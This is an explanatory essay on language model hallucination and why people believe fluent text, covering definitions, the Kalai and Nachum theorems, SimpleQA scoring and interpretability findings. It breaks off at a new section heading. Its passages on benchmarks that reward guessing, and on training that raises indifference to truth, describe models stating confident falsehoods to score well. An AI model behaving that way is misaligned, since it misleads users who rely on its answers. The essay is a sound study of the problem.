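# Fluent but false: language model hallucination and why users believe it

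## What hallucination and overreliance mean

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on vast collections of writing to predict what comes next, and companies build chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT on top of it. The chatbots' answers usually read well, and the false ones read just as well as the true ones. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a plausible statement that a language model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by its source. A person who accepts a false answer has overrelied on the model. The two problems belong together because a false statement does little harm if someone catches it.

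OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article for general readers, describes how researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the PhD dissertation by one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai. The chatbot confidently gave three different titles, all wrong. When they asked for Kalai's birthday, it gave three different dates, also all wrong. Someone who asked each question only once would have seen one title and one date, with little in the wording to suggest that asking again would produce a different answer.

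### One token at a time

In *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, the philosophers Pantsar and Fabry (2024) describe how a chatbot produces such an answer. The program first splits the user's prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into numbers. A neural network then calculates how much each token matters to the others and ranks possible next tokens by probability. The program doesn't always pick the most probable one, because some random choice among the leading candidates makes the text vary more like human writing. It adds the chosen token to the sequence and repeats the computation for the next one.

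The probability of a complete answer is therefore a product of many small predictions:

P(answer) = P(first token, given the prompt) × P(second token, given the prompt and the first token) × …

A language model calculates the probability of a sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its successive words, and no term in that product measures truth. For a well-documented fact, the probable continuation is usually the true one, because so many people have written it down correctly. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability falls on "Paris". After "Adam Kalai's birthday is", a date is just as clearly needed, but little in the training text makes one date more likely than another. The model can still pick one, and the resulting sentence is as well formed as the sentence about Paris.

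This is also why models rarely misspell words. OpenAI explains that spelling and punctuation follow consistent patterns, so those errors disappear as models grow, whereas an arbitrary, rarely mentioned fact can't be inferred from any pattern. The training text also consists of examples of fluent language, without labels marking statements as true or false, and models learn fluency from it most reliably.

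After this first stage, developers train the model further, partly to make its answers more accurate and partly to get it to output "I don't know" when that is the better reply. Many current systems also search the web or write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. These steps can change how often the answer is right, but they don't change the basic procedure, and the prose is good whether the answer is right or wrong. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) treats current models as fluent by default, which makes smooth wording useless for telling good answers from bad.

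### When invention is a fault

The same procedure can produce short stories or names for a new bakery, where users want invention. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) covers only tasks where the reader expects facts, such as summaries and question answering, and notes that creative writing may allow or even require added material. Invented material is a hallucination when the reader has been led to take it as fact, as with a made-up court case in a legal brief.

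Hedged answers are harder to classify. If a model outputs "I am not sure, but maybe 1987" and the year is wrong, Kim and colleagues would not count this as a hallucination, because the hedge gives the reader a reason to check. They use the word only for confident errors, and they count an answer as confident if it expresses no explicit doubt.

Much of the research does not make this distinction. When Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 first authors, of whom 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty and four reported having done so in their own work. Two published "hallucination rates" may therefore measure different things, and comparing them means little without checking both definitions.

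### Contradicting the world, contradicting a document

Some statements contradict the facts. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a hallucination test from Meta, gives the example of a model answering that the most recent Summer Olympics took place in Cape Town, which has never hosted them. Other statements contradict a text the user supplied. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the text gives 2001 as the year of Google's founding and the model answers 1998. Google was founded in 1998, but the answer misreports the text.

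This matters a good deal in practice. A lawyer who asks what a contract states needs an accurate account of it, including any errors. If a model replaces a wrong figure in the contract with the right one without saying so, it has failed at the task.

The usual technical terms are "factuality" for agreement with the world and "faithfulness" for agreement with the supplied text. A second pair, "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", is more confusing because "extrinsic" has two meanings. In the older usage, which the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) follows, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source document, and an extrinsic one adds something that nobody could verify from it. If a summary of an article about Paris added a sentence about the city's rainforest, that sentence would be extrinsic. Bang and colleagues instead call a hallucination extrinsic when it is inconsistent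 with the model's training data. One of their examples is a description of Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist.

Suppose a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics were held. It answers Tokyo, but the correct answer is Paris. Under Bang and colleagues' definition, this is a failure of factuality rather than a hallucination, because the answer agrees with the training data. The distinction makes no difference to a user who relies on the wrong answer, but it helps developers because the two errors need different fixes. Outdated knowledge has to be updated, whereas a model that describes a nonexistent bookshop has to be trained to decline.

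Grounding means trying to base an answer on documents that the user supplies or the system finds by searching. The software adds passages from these documents to the prompt, and the model then generates its answer as it would for any other prompt. This gives the reader something to check the answer against, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer is faithful to the passages or that the passages are true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) analyzes mathematically how training gives rise to errors, and the analysis covers models that search and retrieve as well as those that do not.

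### The dispute over names

Researchers and philosophers have argued for years over what to call these errors. Each name implies an explanation of what went wrong and suggests how to fix it.

"Hallucination" comes from psychology, where it means perceiving something that isn't there. Applied to a chatbot, the word suggests a system that normally perceives the world correctly but has briefly misperceived it, and that better input might correct the error. Pantsar and Fabry object that psychologists do not agree on what hallucinations are, that there is no evidence that chatbots have conscious perceptions, and that a chatbot's answer is language production, which is closer to an action than to a perception. The first objection seems weak, since people often use loosely defined metaphors without difficulty. The third is stronger, because the metaphor suggests a fault in the model's input, when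 the model may have had no input on the subject.

The technology journalist Benj Edwards proposed the term "confabulation" in 2023. Clinicians use it for patients who fill gaps in memory with false stories without intending to deceive. Applied to a language model, the term implies that the model makes false statements because it lacks knowledge, and that supplying the knowledge would fix the problem. Pantsar and Fabry reject this term too, arguing that a chatbot has no personal past to misremember.

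Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" for only some of a model's errors, and they offer a test to identify them. The test is to ask the model the same question in other wordings, without adding hints, and with other settings for how it picks tokens. If any attempt produces a correct answer, the knowledge was accessible, and they call the original error a "semantic illusion". That term comes from a trick question in which people are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark and answer "two", although they know it was Noah. If every attempt produces a confident wrong answer, the error is a confabulation.

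The labels stabilized after about ten rewordings. Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 methods on two models, and the ones meant to correct errors worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations. So "confabulation" accurately describes only some false answers. It probably describes fewer than the test indicates, because one more rewording could always produce a correct answer that the earlier ones missed.

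In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater proposed calling the output "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical sense. Unlike a liar, who keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, a bullshitter does not care about it. In a passage that Pantsar and Fabry quote, Frankfurt writes that "his intention is neither to report the truth nor to conceal it". Frankfurt also points out, in the extract on Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, that bullshit need not be false. Hicks, Humphries and Slater distinguish "hard" bullshit, which is meant to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims, from "soft" bullshit, which is not. They are confident only that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind.

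On this account, the system gives false answers because its purpose is to produce convincing human-like text, so those answers are not malfunctions. The three philosophers write in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* that ChatGPT is bullshitting even when its statements are true. This fits token-by-token generation well, since the same procedure produces both true and false sentences. It fits less well with the training that follows, some of which rewards accuracy.

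Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, takes a middle position, arguing that a model can bullshit by answering factual questions without first assessing whether the answers are true, but that suitable guardrails can prevent this. There is some evidence that indifference to truth comes in degrees. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) introduced an index of this indifference and found that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model by rewarding answers people rate highly, significantly increased it. If training can raise the index, the trait depends at least partly on how developers build each model, which is closer to Fisher's view than to a single judgment about all language models.

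Pantsar and Fabry would drop all three metaphors, and they ask what would be lost. In an earlier study that Kim and colleagues cite, about 40% of researchers preferred another word, "fabrication". "Hallucination" is still in common use, though, and Kim and colleagues keep it as the cover term. The word does little harm as long as readers don't take it as a diagnosis.

### Overreliance, and why "gullibility" is a contested word

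*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines overreliance as relying on a model more than its abilities warrant, either by accepting a wrong output or by handing over a decision that one should have kept. It treats overreliance as a behaviour, unlike trust, which is a state of mind. A programmer who feels uneasy about AI-written code but ships it with a security hole has overrelied, while one who trusts the model completely may still run the tests.

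The opposite of overreliance is underreliance, which means rejecting correct output. Microsoft (2024) defines appropriate reliance as users accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) acknowledges that the field has not fully settled on this definition, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a stricter one, in which people must be able to tell right advice from wrong and then act accordingly.

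The stricter version matters when a system is usually right. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a user who accepts every answer will be right 90% of the time, perhaps more often than he could have managed alone, but will catch no errors. A user who rejects every answer will catch all the errors but also discard the 90% of answers that are correct. Neither user is distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones, so a measure of caught errors needs to be paired with a measure of wrongly rejected answers.

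According to Ibrahim and colleagues, definitions across several disciplines agree that overreliance is typically unintentional and results from a mismatch between what users expect of a system and what it can do. People loosely call it gullibility, which places the cause in the user's character, but that is contested. Skilled professionals also overrely on AI, especially when they lack the time to check. Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI*, a guide for designers, says overreliance happens "typically because AI system design makes it difficult to spot errors". This statement is more credible because a company that sells AI products has no obvious motive to blame the design.

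Character is still relevant, though. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite evidence that people who are less fond of effortful thinking overrely more. And sometimes accepting a false answer is reasonable. Someone who trusts a usually reliable source on a trivial question, and happens to hit one of its rare errors, isn't gullible in any ordinary sense. Researchers can at least count cases of "overreliance" without first deciding who was at fault.

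### Why both rates matter

The number of falsehoods that people end up accepting depends on how often the model is wrong and on how often users notice:

accepted falsehoods = answers × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

The figures below are invented, to show how the two rates interact.

| | Earlier model | Later model | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,000 | 1,000 | – |
| Wrong answers | 100 | 40 | 60% |
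| Errors that users catch | 50 | 4 | 92% |
| Falsehoods that users accept | 50 | 36 | 28% |

The later model makes far fewer errors, and its users are better off. But they benefit less than half as much as the drop in errors would suggest, because they now catch only one error in ten instead of one in two. If the greater reliability also leads them to ask 1,400 questions instead of 1,000, they accept about 50 falsehoods, as many as before.

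Users would also overestimate the improvement. They see only the errors they catch, and those fell from 50 to 4, so the later model looks more than twelve times as reliable as the earlier one. Counting all errors, it is two and a half times as reliable.

The arithmetic gives every falsehood equal weight, but a wrong drug dose can do more harm than a thousand wrong release dates. It also doesn't explain why the catch rate fell. Users may have stopped checking, in which case reminders could help. Or the remaining errors may be the hardest to spot, and users might miss them even if they check as carefully as ever.

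## Theory: why models state falsehoods fluently

Models give some false answers because they reproduce mistakes in their training text. But a model can also give a wrong birthday that nobody ever published, so these mistakes can't be the whole explanation.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Nature, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues make two claims about where the other errors come from. They prove that pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, creates pressure towards false statements even if every sentence in the training text is true. They then argue that later training fails to remove these errors because the best-known tests reward guessing. The first claim is a theorem, though it is uncertain how well its assumptions fit real models. There is less evidence for the second, which is an argument about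 incentives. Three of the four authors work or used to work at OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in hallucination being fixable.

### From writing to sorting

The proof turns a problem about writing into a problem about sorting. Imagine a pile of plausible statements. Half are valid statements drawn from the training text, and half are errors drawn at random. The task is to label each one valid or invalid. A language model can do this without any extra training, because it already assigns a probability to every statement: it labels a statement valid if the probability is above a cut-off and invalid if it is not. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model which sorts badly must also write badly, with an error rate roughly twice its sorting error:

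err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| V, \|V\| | The plausible statements that are valid, including "I don't know", and how many there are |
| E, \|E\| | The plausible statements that are errors, and how many there are |
| err | The probability that a statement the model generates is an error |
| err_iiv | The share of the pile that the model mislabels ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), with the cut-off at 1/\|E\| |
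| δ | The calibration gap: take all statements above the cut-off, and compare the total probability the model gives them with the total they have in the training distribution |

A model can make two kinds of sorting mistake, and each implies errors in its writing. The first is labeling an error as valid, which happens when the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|. The errors share half the pile equally, so each makes up only 1/(2|E|) of it. The model therefore generates the mislabeled error more than twice as often as it appears in the pile.

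Now suppose the model labels valid statements as invalid because their probability is too low. If δ is zero, the model puts as much total probability below the cut-off as the training distribution does. Each valid statement below the cut-off has probability at most 1/|E|, so together they account for only a little of that total, at most |V|/|E|, and the rest must be on errors.

A birthday that never appears in the training text is a good test case for the theorem. Of the 365 possible dates, 364 are wrong. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is just under the cut-off of 1/364, so it labels every date invalid. It is right about the 364 wrong dates and mistaken about the true one, which makes up half the examples to be classified, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the cut-off, so δ is zero. If "I don't know" isn't an option, the theorem then gives an error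 rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

### What calibration means here

Some models never make errors, such as one that outputs "I don't know" to everything or one that only recites sentences from an error-free training text. These models are consistent with the theorem because they concentrate their probability on a few texts, while the training distribution spreads it over many. This makes δ large, so the bound no longer rules out an error rate of zero.

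Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. Its penalty for each real piece of text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that text. If the model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements above the cut-off, multiplying all their probabilities by one factor would be an easy way to lower the penalty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the preprint of the Nature paper, reprints OpenAI's measurements showing that the pretrained GPT-4 model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

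This is a weak condition, and it differs from calibration in the everyday sense of being as sure as one ought to be. It compares what the model writes with what the training text contains. A finished chatbot that outputs "I don't know" far more often than people on the internet do would have a large δ, but it could still be perfectly accurate about its own confidence. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a well-behaved chatbot should be poorly calibrated in their sense. The theorem therefore gives a lower bound on a pretrained model's error rate, and later training can bring the rate below that bound.

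### Facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues use "arbitrary" to describe facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. In their model, each question about such a fact has one right answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others. A language model can only get these answers right if it has seen them in its training text, which raises the question of how many the text leaves out. The missing facts cannot be counted directly because they do not appear in it.

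In 1953, the statistician I. J. Good published an estimate that Alan Turing had devised for this kind of problem. It uses the share of items that appear exactly once to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the statements in the training text appear only once, a statement removed at random has a 20% chance of being absent from the rest of the text. The next statement from the same source is in almost the same position as the removed one, so it too has about a 20% chance of being new.

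The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by N, the number of training examples. For arbitrary facts, whatever the training method, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c, which is 364 for a birthday, and "min" means the smallest such number across all questions. The 2 is the number of valid responses to each question, the right answer and "I don't know".

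The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* derives this from the sorting theorem. If training never revealed the answer to a question, that answer can be treated as if it were drawn at random after training, so the model's sorting is no better than chance on such questions. The sorting error is then about half the unseen share, and multiplying by the factor of 2 recovers the full share. The term containing N, which allows for an unlucky sample, has the general form 6 ln(3N/γ)/√N, where γ is the accepted probability of failure. Setting γ = 0.01 and rounding up gives the numbers above.

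The sampling term can be large. For birthdays with a singleton rate of 20% and δ at zero, the formula gives:

| Training examples (N) | Sampling term | Guaranteed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% |
| 1 billion | 0.5 points | 18.9% |

With 10,000 examples, the sampling term is about 90 percentage points, so the result guarantees no minimum error rate. The paper's rule of thumb, that a 20% singleton rate means errors on at least 20% of birthdays, is a good approximation for very large collections but not for a narrow topic with few examples.

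The 20% is a share of statements, not of people. If a text gives Einstein's birthday eight times and two other people's birthdays once each, the singleton rate is 2 in 10, although two of the three people appear only once. The rule doesn't imply that the model gets those two birthdays wrong, since it may have memorized them. The errors are about people the text leaves out, and the singleton rate only estimates how much is missing.

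Kalai and colleagues also describe a training method whose error rate is close to the floor. It memorizes every answer it sees. On a question it has not seen, it abstains as often as the training text does for that question and otherwise picks an answer at random. Its error rate is at most sr − sr/(max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N, so nobody could prove a much higher floor.

The same method shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text is not enough. People write "I don't know" when they lack the answer. A model that copies how often they write it will abstain at the right overall rate but on the wrong occasions, because the gaps in its information differ from theirs.

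*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the relation on small models, for which the researchers could control how often each fact appeared. They trained bigram models, which predict each word from the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0 to about 50%. The false share could stay below 100% without contradicting the theorem because the models' calibration worsened at the same time.

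They then fine-tuned small neural models on invented biographies and deliberately worsened their calibration by repeating some of the examples. In T5-small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times cut false statements by roughly 40%. In two versions of GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots, the best reduction was 8–10%, and repeating examples late in training made things worse. None of these percentages can reasonably be applied to a large model, but the direction of the main relation held throughout.

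The check was also not fully independent. The journal lists the reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", and these initials and employers match those of two of the theorem's authors.

If the relation does hold at scale, one could estimate a well-calibrated model's hallucination rate from simple counts in its training data, as *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) points out. The scope of that estimate would depend on how a fact is defined. *Innovation* (2026) notes that an earlier version of the framework, by Kalai and Vempala, has no notion of truth. That version treats anything the source of documents could contain as a fact, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The Nature paper instead divides statements into valid ones and errors,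 though it still assumes that the training text contains no errors.

### Capitals and invented references

The bound gives no reason to expect errors on country capitals, because each of them appears many times in the training text. The singleton rate is therefore zero, which makes the right-hand side of the formula negative, so any error rate satisfies the bound. Models rarely make errors on capitals in practice, though the bound doesn't prove that they won't.

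Invented references are harder to explain with the theory. Authors publicize their work, so a typical article is listed on a personal page, in a CV, on a publication server and in other articles' reference lists. Few titles should therefore appear only once in the training data, yet references have been a prominent source of hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is poor representation, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. The sorting theorem covers this case too, since a model can sort badly because its design is unsuitable as well as because it lacks data.

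Their clearest example is the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from the previous two. It should complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and the same sentence about a man with "his mind". Both sentences end in "out of", so the model can't distinguish them and will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on. Modern models can have a similar problem with counting letters. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which hide most of the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1.

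No experiment, though, supports the suggestion that poor representation explains invented references. A theory that attributes errors on rare facts to rarity and errors on common facts to poor representation can fit almost any pattern of errors, so invented references are not evidence for it.

### Why the errors survive later training

After pretraining, developers could in principle train a model to abstain whenever its best answer is likely to be wrong, and they have methods that help. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage developers from using these methods.

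Suppose a model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns none. If a wrong answer costs a point, guessing earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and abstaining is better. In general, with a chance p of being right and a penalty L for being wrong, guessing pays when

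p − (1 − p) × L > 0, that is, when p > L/(1 + L)

The right-hand side is the threshold, t.

| Penalty (L) | Threshold (t) | Average score for guessing at 30% | Average score for guessing at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 | −1.0 |

When a test has no penalty for wrong answers, even a 1% chance of a point is better than none, so abstaining is never the best choice. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful "I don't know" may get 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

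Models with similar accuracy can have very different error rates. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly but only 20.8% incorrectly, because it declined to answer the other 63.2%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, but subtracting one point per error would put GPT-5-mini first, with about −0.05 points per question compared with about −0.56 for o4-mini.

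This establishes that common tests favour guessing, but not how much of the hallucination in current products results from that. Kalai and colleagues' claim that scores guide developers' choices of data, algorithms and models is plausible, but they don't measure the effect. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy, which is evidence that the pressure to score well has limits.

### Open rubrics and the SimpleQA experiment

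They propose printing the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. A question might say that a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1 point, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. Giving half a point for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer would create the same incentive. They want test-makers to add such rules to the tests that already dominate leaderboards, because separate hallucination tests rarely get much attention.

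To see which kind of scoring would encourage a developer to reduce hallucinations, they tried a simple consistency check on four leading models in February 2026. The model answers a question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, the system gives the first answer, and if not, it abstains. The table shows the results without and then with the check. The share of wrong answers is calculated from the published scores, as the accuracy minus the score with a one-point penalty.

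| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Wrong answers, no rule stated | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.28 → 0.09 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.44 → 0.14 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.47 → 0.15 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.30 → 0.20 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

For Gemini 3 Pro, the check removed 19 wrong answers per 100 questions, but also 10 right ones. Most users would probably accept that trade, but a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it for all four models. Under open rubrics, the check improved every model's score at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9.

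Abstaining is pointless at zero penalty, so there the authors replaced the check with a procedure in which the model picks the better of its two answers. The improvement from 0.71 to 0.73 for Gemini 3 Pro therefore doesn't show that the original check stops hurting accuracy once the question states the rule. At the higher penalties, the check also helped when the question didn't mention the rule, so most of the change in incentives comes from penalizing errors at all, which is an old idea.

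Stating the rule seems to help on its own. Without a consistency check, telling the model about a one-point penalty raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Models also abstained more as the stated threshold rose, with one exception, but they still answered far too often. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

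Kalai and colleagues call the experiment stylized and warn against using it to compare the models, since they ran each one on default settings without equalizing costs. They also concede that hidden rules have an advantage, because real users rarely state how sure they want a chatbot to be. The right penalty also varies, since a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for an elevator. Sorting responses into right, wrong and abstaining provides no category for a hedge such as "I would guess", and the preprint adds that a biography with one false detail counts as an error just as much as one with ten. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since a model still gains by guessing when the search finds nothing.

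### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

Other theorists hold that no change in testing could eliminate hallucination. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) treat a language model as a computable function from questions to answers, and count it as hallucinating if any of its answers differs from the correct function's. Their proof uses diagonalization, the method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

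We can list all the models in an enumerable family, including every stage of their training, as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible questions as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. If we define the correct answer to each question sᵢ as something other than the answer hᵢ gives, every model is wrong at least once. If the correct answer to sᵢ must differ from the answers of h₀ through hᵢ, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions. This diagonal argument applies to any computable function, so better training data or a larger network makes no difference.

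The proof's weakness is that it defines the correct answers to differ from the models' outputs, whereas real facts, such as a person's birthday, don't depend on what a model outputs. Xu and colleagues do name real tasks that current models can't do, such as listing every string of length n, which takes exponentially long. But they acknowledge that their result doesn't explain hallucinations on problems that models can compute, and those include most of the factual errors that users meet. They also acknowledge that the theorem doesn't cover models that get extra information from a search engine or a database.

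Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove a slightly stronger version of the impossibility result, then show that a model can err on infinitely many inputs and still have an error probability as close to zero as one likes. For instance, there are infinitely many questions longer than a million words, but hardly anyone asks them. The guarantee requires training data of sufficient quality and quantity, and because it assumes nothing about the structure of language, the amount needed may be far beyond anything practical. They do establish, however, that diagonal arguments can't explain the errors people actually see.

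OpenAI's general-reader article, also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, replies that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain. The preprint describes a system that would never hallucinate. It answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does calculations with a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. Xu and colleagues, who had anticipated this point, agree that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but maintain that any model that answers some questions outside its training data will be wrong in some possible world.

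Both positions are right, but about different things. A logician could define a world in which the calculator's answer to 3 + 8 is wrong, though it is right in ours. A model can therefore avoid hallucination if it gives up enough answers, and the practical dispute is over how many it must give up. The preprint cites further proofs of this tradeoff. For broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce some valid ones.

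### Whether a model can tell what it lacks

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) wrote *Incentives or Ontology?* to rebut the preprint's incentive argument. They argue that a transformer, the type of neural network behind current chatbots, only continues patterns of words. Because it has to output something and has no internal representation of what it knows, they say, no reward could teach it when to abstain. In their view, only an external component that checks claims against a trusted store of facts can make the model abstain when it should. They report that one they built, the Licensing Oracle, prevented all false answers in their tests.

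Part of this argument is consistent with Kalai and colleagues, who also hold that pretraining produces errors before any test is involved. The claim that a transformer can't decline to answer is weak, because "I don't know" is a possible continuation like any other. GPT-5-mini's SimpleQA results count against the more serious claim, that a model has no basis for deciding when to decline. If it had none, its abstentions would fall on questions at random. But it was right on 43% of the questions it answered, and when instructed in the rubric to always guess, it was right on only 22% of all questions. It had evidently been declining the questions it was more likely to get wrong. The Licensing Oracle shows that an external check can work where someone has already compiled the facts, but it doesn't show that other methods can't work.

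*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) takes a position between the two, arguing that computational limits and flawed data guarantee some hallucination and that scoring rules amplify it. This view seems the easiest to reconcile with the evidence, although it leaves open how much each factor contributes.

Research on the internal activity of models gives more direct evidence that they contain some information about the gaps in their knowledge. Researchers traced part of the mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku by looking for features, patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable concepts. In a conversation, features that lead to a refusal are active by default, and features that respond to familiar names suppress them. The model therefore answers "basketball" when a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines to answer the same question about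 Michael Batkin, an unknown name. When the researchers artificially activated the familiar-name features during the Batkin question, the model named a sport, seemingly at random.

Without the chat format, the same model completed a sentence about Batkin's sport with "pickleball". This fits well with the two-stage account, in which pretraining produces the guess and later training adds a mechanism that suppresses it.

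However, the mechanism responds to whether a name is familiar, and a model can recognize a name without having the fact in question. When a user asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. His name had partly suppressed the refusal, although the model had no reliable record of his publications. Some invented references may arise this way. The explanation is incomplete, since the researchers often had to push features far beyond their normal strength to change an answer.

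Similar features exist in Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a forum post, reports that different languages share some of them. In Arabic, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and the features had the same effect on that wrong answer as on right ones.

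## Theory: why people believe fluent text

A reader told that the Eiffel Tower is in Dubai will probably notice the error, because most people know where the tower is. Few readers know a stranger's birthday, so they have to accept the date they are given, look it up or leave the question open. Long before chatbots existed, psychologists had proposed explanations for why people tend to accept such claims. These explanations differ in what they imply about AI answers, and some researchers deny that people are easy to fool.

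### Ease of reading and repetition

Some sentences are easier to take in than others, because the print is clear or because the reader has seen them before. Psychologists call this ease "processing fluency". The term describes the reader's experience rather than the text, though smooth prose normally produces that experience.

In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (1999), the psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which are easy to read on white, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder. The students judged the easy-to-read statements true more often, although a statement's colour has no bearing on whether it is true. The effect was small, with the two averages 0.13 standard deviations apart (d = 0.13). If the judgments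 followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen legible statement would be rated truer than a randomly chosen faint one about 54% of the time, against 50% by chance.

Repetition has a larger effect. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, had students rate the truth of 60 plausible but obscure statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. Ratings rose for the repeated statements, whether true or false, and stayed the same for the others. This is called the illusory truth effect. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects, they estimated the effect at g = 0.37, a measure much like d. By the same reckoning, a repeated statement would be rated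 truer than a new one about 60% of the time.

If processing fluency explains trust in chatbots, polished wording should make people more inclined to believe every answer, right or wrong. This prediction is an extrapolation, since these experiments varied colour and repetition rather than prose style. The effects are also too small to explain on their own why someone would accept a claim outright, although they could sway an undecided reader. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of chatbot users, concluded that their confidence depended mainly on an answer's language, density and style. This only partly fits the fluency account, because dense answers are harder to read. If density makes people trust an answer, they are probably taking detail as a sign of knowledge.

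People may also be able to unlearn the habit. In *Reversing the Truth Effect*, Christian Unkelbach proposed that people treat ease of processing as a sign of truth because the two usually go together in their experience. He put participants through a learning phase in which statements that were easy to process tended to be false, and the effect reversed. Chatbots don't provide this training, because their wrong answers read as well as their right ones. The most a user could learn from them is to ignore fluency. But because many of the answers are right, using chatbots may well reinforce the habit.

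### Belief by default

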